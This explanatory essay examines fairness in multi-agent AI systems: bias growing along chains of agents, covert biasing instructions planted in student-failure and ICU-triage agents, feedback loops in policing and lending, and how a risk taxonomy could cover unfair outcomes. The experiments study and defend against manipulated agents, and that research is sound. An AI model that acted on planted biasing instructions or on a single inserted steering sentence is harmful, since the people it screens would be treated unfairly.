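Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, studied how skewed answers become as they pass from agent to agent. They took 70 scenarios, on matters such as visas and organ transplants, from Anthropic's published discrimination test. They replaced the test's yes-or-no question about one person with a choice between three people of different ages, genders and races. Each agent divided 100% between the three and gave its reasons, which later agents could read. The researchers scored each answer with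 the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. With three options, it is two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest shares, so a split of 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.267, and one of 70%, 20% and 10% scores 0.4.

The scores generally rose along a chain of four agents for all eight models tested. Assigning the agents different professions didn't prevent this. An agent assigned to reflect on earlier answers lowered the score for some models, but the score rose again by the end of the chain. In a more connected design, GPT-4o mini finished at 2.04 times the first agent's score and DeepSeek-R1 at 1.20 times, with a mixture of the two in between.

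Li and colleagues suggest that the first agent has a slight, arbitrary preference and writes a weak reason for it, which later agents treat as evidence. This is a plausible account of how answers become skewed. The score would rise just as much whichever group benefited, so to find out which groups did, they looked at the final choices of a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents. Those choices favoured younger people, women and Black people.

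That is a gap between social groups, but the instructions may have contributed to it. In one design, the first agent's prompt includes an instruction to consider "age, race, gender, and other demographic characteristics". A visa office would hopefully give its agents different instructions.

Another example is more worrying because it could plausibly happen without such an instruction. A chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents gave balanced answers about a visa until the researchers added a sentence saying that innovative achievements often come from young people. The first agent then favoured the youngest applicant, and the others reinforced its choice. An agent that searches the web could find a similar sentence that nobody had planted.

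### When interaction lowers bias

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some agents a bias to test whether their teams would amplify or suppress it. The agents predicted which students would fail a course, and some had covert instructions to favour either female or male students in borderline cases. The bias score adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the instructions cut the rate from 30% to 20% among female students and raised it from 30% to 35% among male students, the score would be 0.15.

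According to the abstract, when every agent in a team is biased, the team's bias can exceed the sum of the agents' individual biases. The researchers tested this using data on 395 maths students and a team of three agents: one explained patterns in the data, one made predictions and one judged disagreements. They biased each agent separately, then all three together. The scores for instructions that favoured female students were as follows.

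| Model | Sum of the three separate scores | All three agents biased together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The combined score is higher than the sum for only two of the five models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, and the difference for GPT-5.4 is small enough to be chance. The claim therefore clearly holds only for Gemini 3.

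In the same study, a team with a conventional statistical model and a judge reduced the effect of a biased prediction agent by 74% on average, compared with a simpler team that had neither. The team used the statistical model's estimate when it agreed with the agent's prediction, and the judge decided when they disagreed.

The method worked because nobody had given the statistical model the covert instructions. It worked less well when the judge was biased too, as the score of 0.366 for Gemini 3 shows. The score also measures only changes from the team's normal behaviour, so it would miss any unfairness the statistical model had learned from past results.

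Adding only the explaining agent, which was asked for advice on making fair predictions, weakened the planted bias on Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen but strengthened it on GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

An agent can also moderate another agent's bias through debate. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, ran 600 debates between pairs of agents about how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing time among eight patients. One agent had documents describing an ethical framework. The other either had no such guidance or was told to put some patients last because of their age, gender, race, class or citizenship. After three rounds, each agent submitted a final plan.

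One measure is the share of the worst-off patient's needs that a plan meets. It is lenient, because any amount of a resource counts as meeting the need for it. When the first agent followed Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off, the biased agent's final plan scored 0.061. It scored 0.503 when the first agent followed a prioritarian framework, which gives extra weight to disadvantaged people.

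The biased agent's proposals therefore depended heavily on its opponent, which supports the claim that debate moderated its bias. However, these scores are for final plans, so they don't show how far the biased agent moved from its opening position. The influence may also have gone both ways, since the Rawlsian agent's plan scored 0.668 against an opponent without planted bias but 0.593 against the biased one.

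A hospital would still have to choose between the two final plans. In the Rawlsian debates, choosing the biased agent's plan would leave somebody with almost nothing.

Chaki and colleagues connect these limits to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They conclude that no form of debate can guarantee a fair outcome. The connection is loose, because equal treatment of social groups isn't one of Arrow's conditions. For example, the theorem wouldn't prevent a hospital from removing race from the patients' files before the debate.

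Interaction seems most likely to reduce bias when a team has an independent source of evidence or an agent with a reason to object. The chains that Li and colleagues tested mostly had neither. Each agent had little information about the people it was choosing between except their age, gender and race, and it read the earlier agents' reasons for their choices.

### From simulations to real decisions

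A small simulation can disprove the claim that fair agents always make a fair team, because one counterexample is enough, but it can't show how often the teams that companies use are unfair. Madigan and colleagues chose their teams to encourage debate between different models, whereas a bank might choose three copies of the cheapest one. The income and credit data in their study are standard test sets from the 1990s, which the models may have seen in training. Wu and colleagues warn against assuming that effects in real systems would be the same size as the ones they found.

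The simulations also leave out much of what happens around a real decision, such as a loan officer overruling the agents or a rejected customer appealing or going elsewhere. The results varied by model too. GPT-5.4 barely responded to most of the covert instructions while Gemini 3 responded strongly, so a bank can't assume that a result for one model will hold for its replacement.

A more basic limitation is that the agents in each experiment work together on one task. The two lenders are separate companies whose systems never communicate, so experiments on discussion between agents reveal little about them. A bank can test its own team of agents before using it, but neither lender can test the two systems together, because it doesn't know whom the other has rejected.

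### Error propagation and emergent agency

The harm to group B requires two lenders, so the taxonomy's exclusion of single-system risks doesn't apply to it. Two existing entries might already cover both this harm and the results on teams of agents. One is error propagation, a part of network effects, which is the corruption of information as it travels between agents. Hammond and colleagues mention that information may become slightly more biased each time it passes through a system, which fits the chains of agents very well.

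It doesn't fit the lenders, because they exchange no information and neither has made an error by its own standards. The same chapter remarks more generally that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally, which fits better. But an engineer who took this advice would still need to know what to measure, since the total number of approvals, for instance, is the same for both groups.

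The other candidate is emergent agency. Madigan and colleagues call the bias in their agent teams emergent because they couldn't trace it to any one agent. Hammond and colleagues similarly define emergent behaviour as something the whole does but none of its parts does, and they distinguish it from accumulation. The tenant who needs three approvals is a case of accumulation, since each system adds a little to the gap. The lenders are closer to emergence, because neither has a gap on its own.

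However, this category covers only goals and capabilities that a group of agents acquires, and an unequal chance of getting a loan is neither. Hammond and colleagues are willing to say that a group has a goal whenever this helps to predict what it will do. Saying that the lending market has the goal of excluding group B would not improve the prediction, because the approval rates and the overlap are already enough to predict exactly how many people will be excluded. It might also lead a regulator to look for an intention that nobody had.

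## Feedback loops that keep a disadvantage in place

So far, group B has applied for loans only once. If each refusal also lowers an applicant's credit score, people in group B will start next year further behind, even if neither lender changes its rules. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs.

The 2025 taxonomy covers feedback loops under destabilising dynamics, and its main example is a stock market crash. Fairness researchers use the term for decisions that shape the data used for later decisions. Such a loop can leave a group at the same disadvantage for years without ever causing a crash.

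### A crash that everyone could see

Hammond and colleagues treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how things change over time. If the agents learn, their strategies change too. Game theorists often study equilibria, where no agent has a reason to change its strategy, but agents that keep adapting to each other may never reach one. Their strategies may cycle, or behave so chaotically that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different result.

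During the crash of 6 May 2010, trading volume was almost eight times what it was at the same time the day before. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but didn't cause it. Hammond and colleagues consider speed the distinguishing feature of a flash crash. Competition pushes firms to use agents that trade much faster than people can supervise them, which leaves little time to react when something goes wrong.

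The chapter defines feedback loops broadly enough to cover the fairness cases, because it includes loops that dampen change as well as loops that amplify it. But the chapter is about instability, and a lasting disadvantage can be stable. The convention that gave Blues more than Greens, for example, was an equilibrium. An analyst looking for sudden or erratic changes would have no reason to notice a group that has paid too much interest every year for a decade.

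### Two districts with the same amount of crime

The best-known fairness example is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models what happens when those patrols add to the records.

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. The records start with 60 incidents in North and 40 in South, perhaps because the police used to patrol North more. Each day one officer visits one district and is equally likely to find an incident in either. Only incidents the officer finds go into the records.

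If the officer chooses a district at random in proportion to the records, the next incident has a 60% chance of coming from North. North would then have 61 of 101 records. If the incident comes from South, North will have 60 of 101. On average, North's share will be

(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) ÷ 101 = 60.6 ÷ 101 = 60%

The same calculation applies to every later incident, so North's expected share stays at 60%. If the officer instead always goes to the district with more records, South never gets another visit and North's share rises towards 100%.

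| Incidents found since the start | North's share if patrols follow the records in proportion (average) | North's share if every patrol goes to the district with more records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 80% |
| 300 | 60% | 90% |
| 900 | 60% | 96% |

The first loop keeps the disparity stable, while the second makes it keep growing. Under both loops, the police do not learn that the districts are the same.

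The 60% is an average over many possible cities. In any one city, early luck moves the share up or down, and it then settles because each new record matters less. Ensign and colleagues show that it settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting records. With starting records of 60 and 40, South has about a 2% chance of ending up with more patrols. With 6 and 4, the chance would be about 25%.

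Who is worse off depends on what the patrols do. If they mostly arrest people for drug possession, drug users in North are worse off because they are 1.5 times as likely to meet an officer as drug users in South. If they mostly deter burglars, people in South are worse off because they get less protection. Either way, the amount of crime doesn't justify the difference in patrols.

A runaway loop can develop even if the city splits patrols in proportion to each district's recorded crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in the other, patrols split this way will eventually all go to the second. An allocation that matched the crime rates would send it about 52%. But if both districts started with 50 records, it would typically take more than a trillion new ones for the second to reach even a 90% share. Software that discards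 old records can reach that share much sooner.

The researchers also ran simulations based on Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use in the first was only about 1.6 times as high. When the simulation gradually discarded old records, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area, which should have received 61%. In tests of PredPol, a commercial program, predictions varied greatly between runs and didn't settle on either a single area or the right rates.

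Crimes that residents report can weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police regardless of where patrols are sent. But giving these reports half the weight still left the simulated patrols divided wrongly between areas. Even that result depends on reports reflecting the true crime rate in every area, which Ensign and colleagues admit is doubtful.

### What a decision can change

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by the part of the decision process they pass through.

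| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | A college admits few people from one group, and fewer of them apply next year |
| Individual | The person | A news feed shifts its readers' opinions |
| Feature | What the system can observe about the person | A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score |
| Model | The data that developers use to train the system | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them |
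| Outcome | The result that the system is trying to predict | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

Predictive policing creates a model loop, because where police patrol determines which incidents enter the data. Several loops can operate at once. For example, a lender's decision can affect a borrower's finances, their credit score, their chance of repaying, the lender's data and whether the borrower applies again.

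Individual loops and feature loops need different remedies. In an individual loop, a year without work has weakened an applicant's skills, so an employer who assesses her accurately may still reject her, and she may need training. In a feature loop, her skills are unchanged and the employer only dislikes the gap in her CV, so ignoring the gap would be enough. Pagan and colleagues associate individual loops with what they call historical bias, where the data correctly describe people whom earlier decisions have harmed.

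Each of the five loops can occur with only one system. The 2025 taxonomy excludes single-system risks, so it would leave out the policing example if one city used one program to direct its patrols, however unfair the result.

Some loops pass between systems more easily than others. A person takes their skills, credit score and debts with them to the next lender or employer, so individual, feature and outcome loops can easily connect organisations that never communicate. Sampling and model loops are more likely to stay inside one organisation, because each has its own applicants and training data. They can still spread if companies pool their data or if someone gives up looking for work.

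Pagan and colleagues ask whether a system with a feedback loop settles down, and whether it settles somewhere desirable. They avoid calling loops "positive" or "negative" because some people use those words to mean amplifying and dampening, and others to mean good and bad. In one of their simulations, a website's 1,000 users were split about evenly between two groups. Users left if the site didn't recommend a particular item to them, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. One group shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed small. Its members were less interested in the item from the start, so some of the departures reflect taste rather than unfairness.

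In another simulation, feedback removed a bias. The website initially underestimated one group's interest, and its estimates improved as it observed more of those users' clicks. A feedback loop can therefore correct a mistake if it produces accurate information about the people the system misjudged, but the officer who never visits South gets no such information.

### From one refusal to the next

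A feedback loop can form across several lenders through an ordinary credit file. *FairSense* (2025) describes how someone refused a loan may apply for others, and each application adds a credit check that lowers their score further. Suppose Omar has a score of 662 and each application lowers it by three points. The first lender requires 670 and refuses him. The second requires 660 and would have accepted him before he made the first application, but his score is now 659.

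Omar's score fell because he had to keep applying after the first lender refused him. The two lenders haven't exchanged messages and don't need to use the same model, and the second may not know about the refusal. This differs from the pymetrics case, where an applicant's reused game results would have been the same if the first employer had accepted her.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025), in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, model a different loop, in which a group can get loans but always pays more for them. A mainstream bank charges low interest and a subprime bank charges more. Everyone applies to both and takes the cheaper offer. The majority and minority groups are equally profitable to lend to on average, but the mainstream bank overestimates how much returns from the minority group vary.

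Banks limit their risk of large losses. Suppose the mainstream bank expects to earn $10 million from the minority group, but will lend only if the chance of losing more than $20 million is at most 5%. If profits follow a bell curve, the worst 5% of outcomes are at least 1.645 standard deviations below the average.

- With the true standard deviation of $15 million, they start at 10 − 1.645 × 15 = −14.7, a loss of $14.7 million.
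- With the bank's estimate of $25 million, they start at 10 − 1.645 × 25 = −31.1, a loss of $31.1 million.

The bank would lend to minority borrowers if it knew their true risk, but it overestimates that risk and refuses. Since it makes them no loans, it sees no repayments and never corrects the estimate. The subprime bank can accept more risk because it charges more interest. Minority borrowers take its loans because they have no other offer, and neither bank has a reason to change.

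The mainstream bank's mistake is a model loop, which could happen with only one bank. With the second bank, the harm is in the price of loans, so a regulator who counted only how many people had loans might see no difference between the groups.

The subprime bank also has the repayment records that could correct the mistake, but the mainstream bank can't see them. Closer links between the banks might make this market fairer, whereas similar links in a stock market might help a crash spread. Sharing the records wouldn't fully solve the problem, because higher interest can itself cause defaults, which could make the subprime bank's customers look riskier than they would have been with a cheaper loan.

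Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that such a trap is possible, but do not show that it is common. They cite Bayer and colleagues (2016), who found that Black and Hispanic borrowers in the US were more concentrated at high-risk lenders, even among people with good credit records. The trap would produce this pattern, but so would direct discrimination by mainstream banks.

A similar loop could operate in hiring. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) argues that automated screening rejects capable people for reasons such as unusual wording or employment gaps, and that repeated rejection makes their job searches longer. If so, the first rejection lengthens the gap that the next employer's system counts against the applicant. The paper tests only the claim about wording, in a small simulation.

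There is even less evidence from real job searches. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026), which builds on the same argument, concedes that it remains unclear how much automated screening itself prolongs job searches. To measure this, researchers would have to follow similar applicants after some were accepted and others rejected, and separate the effect of rejection from its causes.

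Hammond and colleagues describe a loop across several systems in their ethics chapter, but it concerns a different harm. One agent recommends news to a user and another social media posts. Each agent's early suggestions shape what the user believes, and both agents then adjust to those beliefs, which could entrench the beliefs faster than a single agent would. The lending loop has the same structure, with a credit file in place of the user's beliefs. In a footnote in the same chapter, they distinguish the risks they discuss from "biased feedback loops", such as those caused by biased historical data, which they say others had already studied.

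### Whether a pause would help

Hammond and colleagues suggest that, to prevent destabilising dynamics, regulators could require systems to pause or return to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses certain thresholds. They mention the temporary halt to trading during the 2010 crash, and circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too sharply. For the most important systems, they also consider limits on how much and how often agents learn, and on how many can interact.

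A circuit breaker responds to change, so it wouldn't trip if patrols stayed at 60 to 40. The city could set one to trip when North's share passed 80%, which would catch the runaway version. But if patrols resumed with the same records and rule, North's share would start rising again. A pause is more useful for a problem that is likely to pass, such as a brief shortage of buyers, than for biased records, which are still there when the pause ends.

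Returning to an earlier strategy helps only if that strategy was fair. The records in the policing example and the bank's estimate in the lending example were both biased from the start.

Limiting how much agents learn would slow the runaway patrols, but it could prolong the mainstream bank's mistake, because the bank needs to learn more about minority borrowers. If a regulator persuaded the bank to start lending to them but also made it update its estimates less often, those borrowers would wait longer for cheap loans.

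Pauses could help with disadvantages that build up quickly. Suppose Omar asks an AI agent to find him a loan, and it applies to twenty lenders in a minute. If each application lowered his credit score by three points, it would fall by 60 points before he noticed. A rule that made the agent stop after two refusals would protect him from most of that drop, though it wouldn't get him a loan. The risks that the taxonomy attributes to speed therefore apply to a single person's credit file as well as to a market.

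Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that corrects the data instead. The more often police visit a district, the more of its newly found incidents the city should leave out of the records. At 60 to 40, the city would keep 40% of the incidents found in North and 60% of those found in South:

- North: 60% of visits × 40% kept = 24%
- South: 40% of visits × 60% kept = 24%

Both districts would now add records at the same rate. After 900 more records, North would on average have 510 out of 1,000, or 51%. The city would have to change only the data that the software receives. When the researchers tried this with PredPol, its predictions were still noisy, but they varied around the correct rates.

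The correction can't work if every patrol goes to North, because there would be no incidents from South to keep. The city would have to send some patrols to South that it wouldn't send based on its records alone. Similarly, the mainstream bank has to make some loans that it would refuse based on its own estimate.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert propose a temporary subsidy to cover part of the risk of those loans. In the example, a guarantee of $11.1 million would cut the bank's estimated loss from $31.1 million to the $20 million it can accept. The bank would then lend, see repayments and lower its estimate until it no longer needed the guarantee. In their model, competition would also remove the subprime bank's extra charge. This works only if the bank had overestimated how much returns from the group vary. Otherwise, it would need the guarantee indefinitely.

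Neither the bank nor anyone monitoring it knows whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that simple ways of dealing with this gap don't guarantee fairness over time. It proposes using a second model to predict the missing outcomes and accounting for how confident those predictions are. In partly simulated tests, this method was about as fair and accurate as one with access to everyone's true outcomes. A real lender couldn't run that comparison without lending to people it would normally refuse.

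## Whether to absorb fairness, add a category or keep the two apart

The 2025 taxonomy lists feedback loops but has no instruction for evaluators to check whether the people stuck in one mostly belong to the same group. One solution is to ask who bears the harm in every category, and another is to add a category for unfair outcomes. Some would leave fairness to the researchers who specialise in it. Others would say the usual evaluation methods leave out too much for any of these approaches to work.

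A tenant's case shows how these positions differ. A town has 80 vacant flats, 100 people who want one, and five landlords. Each landlord uses an AI agent to handle applications, and all five agents use the same screening model. Most applicants have their own agents, which submit complete files within seconds. Grace doesn't have one, so she fills in the forms by hand, and the model treats any gap in a form as a sign of risk. She has paid her rent on time for ten years, but all five landlords refuse her.

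| Applicants | Number | Get a flat | Refused by all five landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI agent | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Without an AI agent | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The landlords let every flat, and the model's approval rate is the same for men and women and for every ethnic group. Twenty people would have gone without a flat whatever the landlords did, so any complaint has to be about which twenty people went without one.

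### Adding a question to every category

The argument for absorbing fairness into the existing categories has three premises. It is a reconstruction, since no author discussed here makes this argument about the 2025 taxonomy.

1. The taxonomy already lists the mechanisms that make harm fall unevenly, such as correlated failures, selection pressures and feedback loops.
2. An evaluator who tests for one of these mechanisms can record results for each person and group as well as the total.
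3. This is simpler than adding a category, which would describe the same mechanisms a second time.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, come closest to this view in print. They argue that both safety and fairness depend mainly on which agents see each other's answers, in what order, and how the system combines those answers. Evaluators should therefore test the whole system for both.

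In their experiment, four agents judged 5,760 invented credit applications in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. When the agents decided one after another, changing only their order moved the approval rate by 14 percentage points, even with models of 70 billion parameters. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first.

Bajaj and colleagues also tried having the agents decide separately, with a judge combining their answers. With the smallest model, this system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. The gaps between social groups shrank because nearly everyone was approved, but a lender would have learned almost nothing about who could repay. An evaluator who looked only at the gaps would have recorded an improvement, which is a good reason to record fairness alongside other results instead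 of in a separate audit.

The result fits less well with their claim that interaction matters more than model size. Under the same arrangement, a much larger model approved 75% of low-credit applicants and 90% of high-credit ones, so size determined whether the system was useful.

In Grace's case, an evaluator who took this approach would classify the shared model under network effects. The record would show that the same 20 people failed every screen, and that they included half of the people without agents but only an eighth of the people with agents.

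However, a question about who bears the harm applies only once something counts as a harm. The shared model didn't break down and no flat stood empty, so an evaluator might see no failure and leave the question blank. Evaluators could avoid this by recording who gets what in every test, whether or not anything has failed.

This would work, but it requires many comparisons. An evaluator who compared six pairs of groups for each of the taxonomy's 33 instances would make 198 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about ten would look significant by chance even if the agents treated everyone equally. The evaluator would also need to know which of the real gaps matter. For example, few people would call it unjust if Monday applicants did better than Friday applicants.

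### A failure mode for unjust cooperation

People who want agents to cooperate usually want the terms to be fair too. None of the three failure modes that Hammond and colleagues define covers efficient cooperation on unfair terms, as when Clara gets all twelve hours on the shared computer. This suggests a fourth failure mode, which we can call unjust cooperation. The argument is again a reconstruction, although several authors make parts of it.

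The main difficulty is that an evaluator would have to decide what justice requires before counting any failures. Two evaluators with different theories of justice could count different numbers of failures in the same records. When Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that act for several people at once, they mention egalitarian, prioritarian and contractualist approaches without choosing between them.

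A defender could try several ways of defining the category without a full theory of justice, but Grace's case creates problems for most of them.

- **Being worse off than before.** This is easy to check if the evaluator knows what would have happened without the agents. But if landlords used to refuse Grace for other reasons, she has lost nothing.
- **Different treatment of people in identical positions.** This covers the convention that gave Blues more than Greens. Grace's form has gaps and other people's forms don't, so somebody has to decide whether the gaps should count.
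- **Breaking a published rule.** The landlords could announce their criteria, and any departure would be a failure. But the landlords would write the criteria, and Grace would have no say.
- **Unfair procedure.** Chaki and colleagues cite work by Binkyte (2025) that judges agents by whether they justify their decisions, show respect and are open about their procedures. All five agents could do this perfectly and still refuse her.

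*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) offers a more promising definition. Its view of screening systems as bottlenecks came up in the debate about repeated rejection. Following the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, the paper separates a bottleneck's severity from its legitimacy. Severity depends on how many people and opportunities the bottleneck affects, and on whether failing is an absolute bar or only a disadvantage. Legitimacy depends on whether the bottleneck has a good justification.

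They illustrate the difference with a society in which only warriors get good food, housing and pay, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes a warrior. Even if every child had the same training and the contest were perfectly accurate, it would still be a severe bottleneck, because a child with a talent for music would have no other route to a good life.

An evaluator can measure severity from the pattern of outcomes alone. In Grace's town, nobody can rent any vacant flat without passing the screening model, so the evaluator would record a severe bottleneck. That measurement would not settle whether gaps in a form are a good reason to refuse someone.

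Jain and colleagues also explain why the evaluator should count outcomes rather than shared models. They imagine a rich society where one algorithm decides who does well, but it rewards 99% of people and leaves out a different 1% each year, so nobody stays shut out for long. Conversely, five different models could all refuse Grace, as happened to some applicants in the pymetrics records.

But even if we can measure a bottleneck's severity without a theory of justice, we need one to call the bottleneck a failure. The exam that qualifies surgeons is a severe bottleneck too, since nobody can get any surgical job without passing it, yet most people are glad it exists. Jain and colleagues argue that severity can justify intervention even when a bottleneck is legitimate. Their argument assumes that people should have several routes to a good life, and someone who thinks flats should go to the strongest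 applicants would disagree. The definition would also miss Clara and David's case, because one bad bargain isn't a bottleneck.

A better defence of the fourth failure mode is that the existing ones aren't neutral either. The Pareto criterion avoids comparing one person's gains with another's, but it takes everyone's preferences as given. Suppose a landlord would rather leave a flat empty than let it to a family of another ethnicity. Letting it to them would leave him worse off by his own standards, so the empty flat is on the Pareto frontier and doesn't count as conflict. To call it a failure, an evaluator would have to disregard his preference, which requires a view about which preferences deserve weight. Identifying collusion also requires a judgement about which cooperation is unwanted.

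So a category that relies on value judgements wouldn't be new, but people disagree about some judgements much more than others. Nearly everyone objects to waste, and competition law settles many questions about cartels. A narrow version of the fourth failure mode, limited to terms that discrimination law forbids, would have similar support. In many countries it would cover the landlord with the empty flat, but it would cover Grace only if the law protected people without AI agents.

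### Leaving fairness to its own field

Hammond and colleagues set limits for their taxonomy that suggest a case for dividing the work, though they don't argue that safety researchers should ignore fairness.

1. A taxonomy that sticks to technical risks from several agents is easier to write and to use.
2. Fairness already has its own researchers, conferences and methods.
3. Those researchers will study the harms that the taxonomy leaves out.

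The argument for a narrow scope is reasonable. Hammond and colleagues say they also leave out almost all the possible benefits of multi-agent systems, and suggest that the most important of these may be the more widespread and evenly distributed ones. Including every way people could miss out on those benefits would have made a very different taxonomy.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence". Kasirzadeh also worked on the 2025 taxonomy. According to the paper, the arrangement has advantages because people who disagree about AI can still form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators. But problems that belong partly to both fields can be overlooked, and researchers in each field may repeat work already done in the other.

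The harms most likely to be overlooked are those that take several systems to produce, as when the two lenders each treat both groups equally but together leave more of group B without a loan. Fairness researchers have studied these harms. Dwork and Ilvento proved that fair systems can be unfair in combination, and Toups and colleagues measured how often commercial systems fail the same people.

Research on fairness in multi-agent systems is still far from complete. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (2026), a review of research, found that researchers in different strands of the field measure different aspects of fairness with their own methods, so their results aren't comparable. It also found no single study that covered all the fairness concerns that arise when agents coordinate in software work.

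Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers, collected up to July 2025, for engagement between the two fields. They classified 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. Of the 163 that did engage, only six discussed the idea that systems can be safe individually but unsafe together, a theme that includes collusion and correlated failures.

The six papers show how rarely the fields meet on this subject, but they don't measure how much research exists, because a paper about fairness across several lenders would count as disengaged if it never discussed AI safety. Many disengaged papers also had no reason to mention the other field. A language model classified the papers, and the researchers' agreement with it was moderate until they read its reasons and revised some of their own scores.

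In Grace's town, a safety evaluator would record that one fault in the shared model could stop all letting. A fairness auditor would compare the model's approval rates by sex and ethnicity and find them equal. Both would be right, but neither would record that Grace has no landlord left to apply to.

A defender of separation could reply that the safety evaluator and the auditor only need to talk to each other. If the evaluator told the auditor which landlords share the model, the auditor could look for people they all refuse. This would help if someone were responsible for passing on the information. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly recommend that researchers from both fields define shared problems together. They don't want a full merger, because separate lines of research can preserve ideas that a forced synthesis would dilute.

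### What the evaluator's model leaves out

All three positions assume that an evaluator can find unfairness by measuring the right things in a model of the system. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues questioned this assumption for fairness research and described five "abstraction traps". The table gives each trap's definition from *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and shows how an evaluator could fall into it in Grace's case.

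| Trap | The mistake | In Grace's case |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that is meant to be fair | Simulating the landlords' agents without the applicants who have none |
| Portability | Moving a solution to a setting where it doesn't fit | Applying the four-fifths hiring rule to flats |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness | Equalising approval rates without letting Grace correct her file |
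| Ripple effect | Overlooking how technology changes the behaviour around it | Missing that tenants stop asking for repairs, in case a dispute counts against them later |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution is technical | Improving the model when the town needs more flats |

The argument starts from the claim that fairness depends on a whole arrangement, including its institutions and everyone it affects. An evaluation can only measure what its model includes, and a simulation of AI agents may include only the agents and the people they act for. Adding a fairness metric to such a simulation would give more detail about those parties but still leave out the institutions and the other people affected.

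Selbst and colleagues were writing about fairness research. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to AI safety. They argue that each field reduces a social problem to a form its own tools can handle. Fairness researchers, for instance, may treat decisions about loans like decisions about whom to jail before trial, although banks and courts work very differently. Applying the argument to the 2025 taxonomy goes a step beyond the 2021 paper.

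Even the way a researcher phrases a question can limit what they consider. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticises studies that define fairness and accuracy as quantities to trade against each other. An evaluator who asked how much accuracy the landlords must give up to accept Grace would be assuming that refusing her was accurate. *When fairness is an abstraction* (2023), on AI in Swedish schools, makes the related point that it is hard to know how to use AI fairly in a setting without understanding that setting.

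An evaluator who accepted this critique would start with Grace and record why she has no agent, whether she can appeal and who could change the result. The right response depends on why she has no agent. If agents are too expensive, a subsidy might help. But Sharp and colleagues warn that people with few other resources are likely to depend on their agents most, which leaves them more exposed when an agent works badly or its service is interrupted.

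Grace might have an agent that the landlords' website blocks. Pattison and colleagues report that platforms often block agents secretly. They see a US lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity as moving toward a standard under which an agent would need permission from the platform as well as from its user. If the website blocked Grace's agent, a survey of who owns one would put her in the wrong row of the table. Pattison and colleagues propose that platforms disclose how they treat agents, which would let an evaluator find out about the block.

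The problem with the critique is that it applies to every model, since none includes everything. After adding Grace, an evaluator could add her bank, the planning office and the bus company, and a critic could still name something missing. Meanwhile, the landlords would go on using the model. Incomplete measurements can also be very useful. The pymetrics records contain nothing about how good the applicants were, but they did show that some people failed every screen.

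Andrus and colleagues accept that technical work always has to draw a boundary. They want researchers to explain where they drew it to the people affected, and to ask questions before they start, such as whether a technical solution is worth designing and whether the model includes everyone relevant. Their critique is therefore more useful for checking what to measure than for arguing against measurement. At a minimum, the model should include everyone who applies for a flat. Whether it should include the planning office depends on whether the evaluation could influence how many flats the town builds.

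### Costs in scope, clarity and attention to catastrophic risk

| Approach | Scope | Clarity | Attention to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask who gets what in every category | More data from every test | Many gaps, and no rule for which ones matter | Small cost if evaluators can reuse the data |
| Add a fourth failure mode | Outcomes that the agents' users may be happy with | Results depend on a standard of justice | Common unfair outcomes could crowd out rare disasters |
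| Keep the fields separate | No change to the taxonomy | Clear categories, but unclear responsibility for harms that fall between them | Little direct cost |
| Widen the model to people and institutions | No obvious limit | Findings that are hard to compare between cases | Large cost in evaluators' time |

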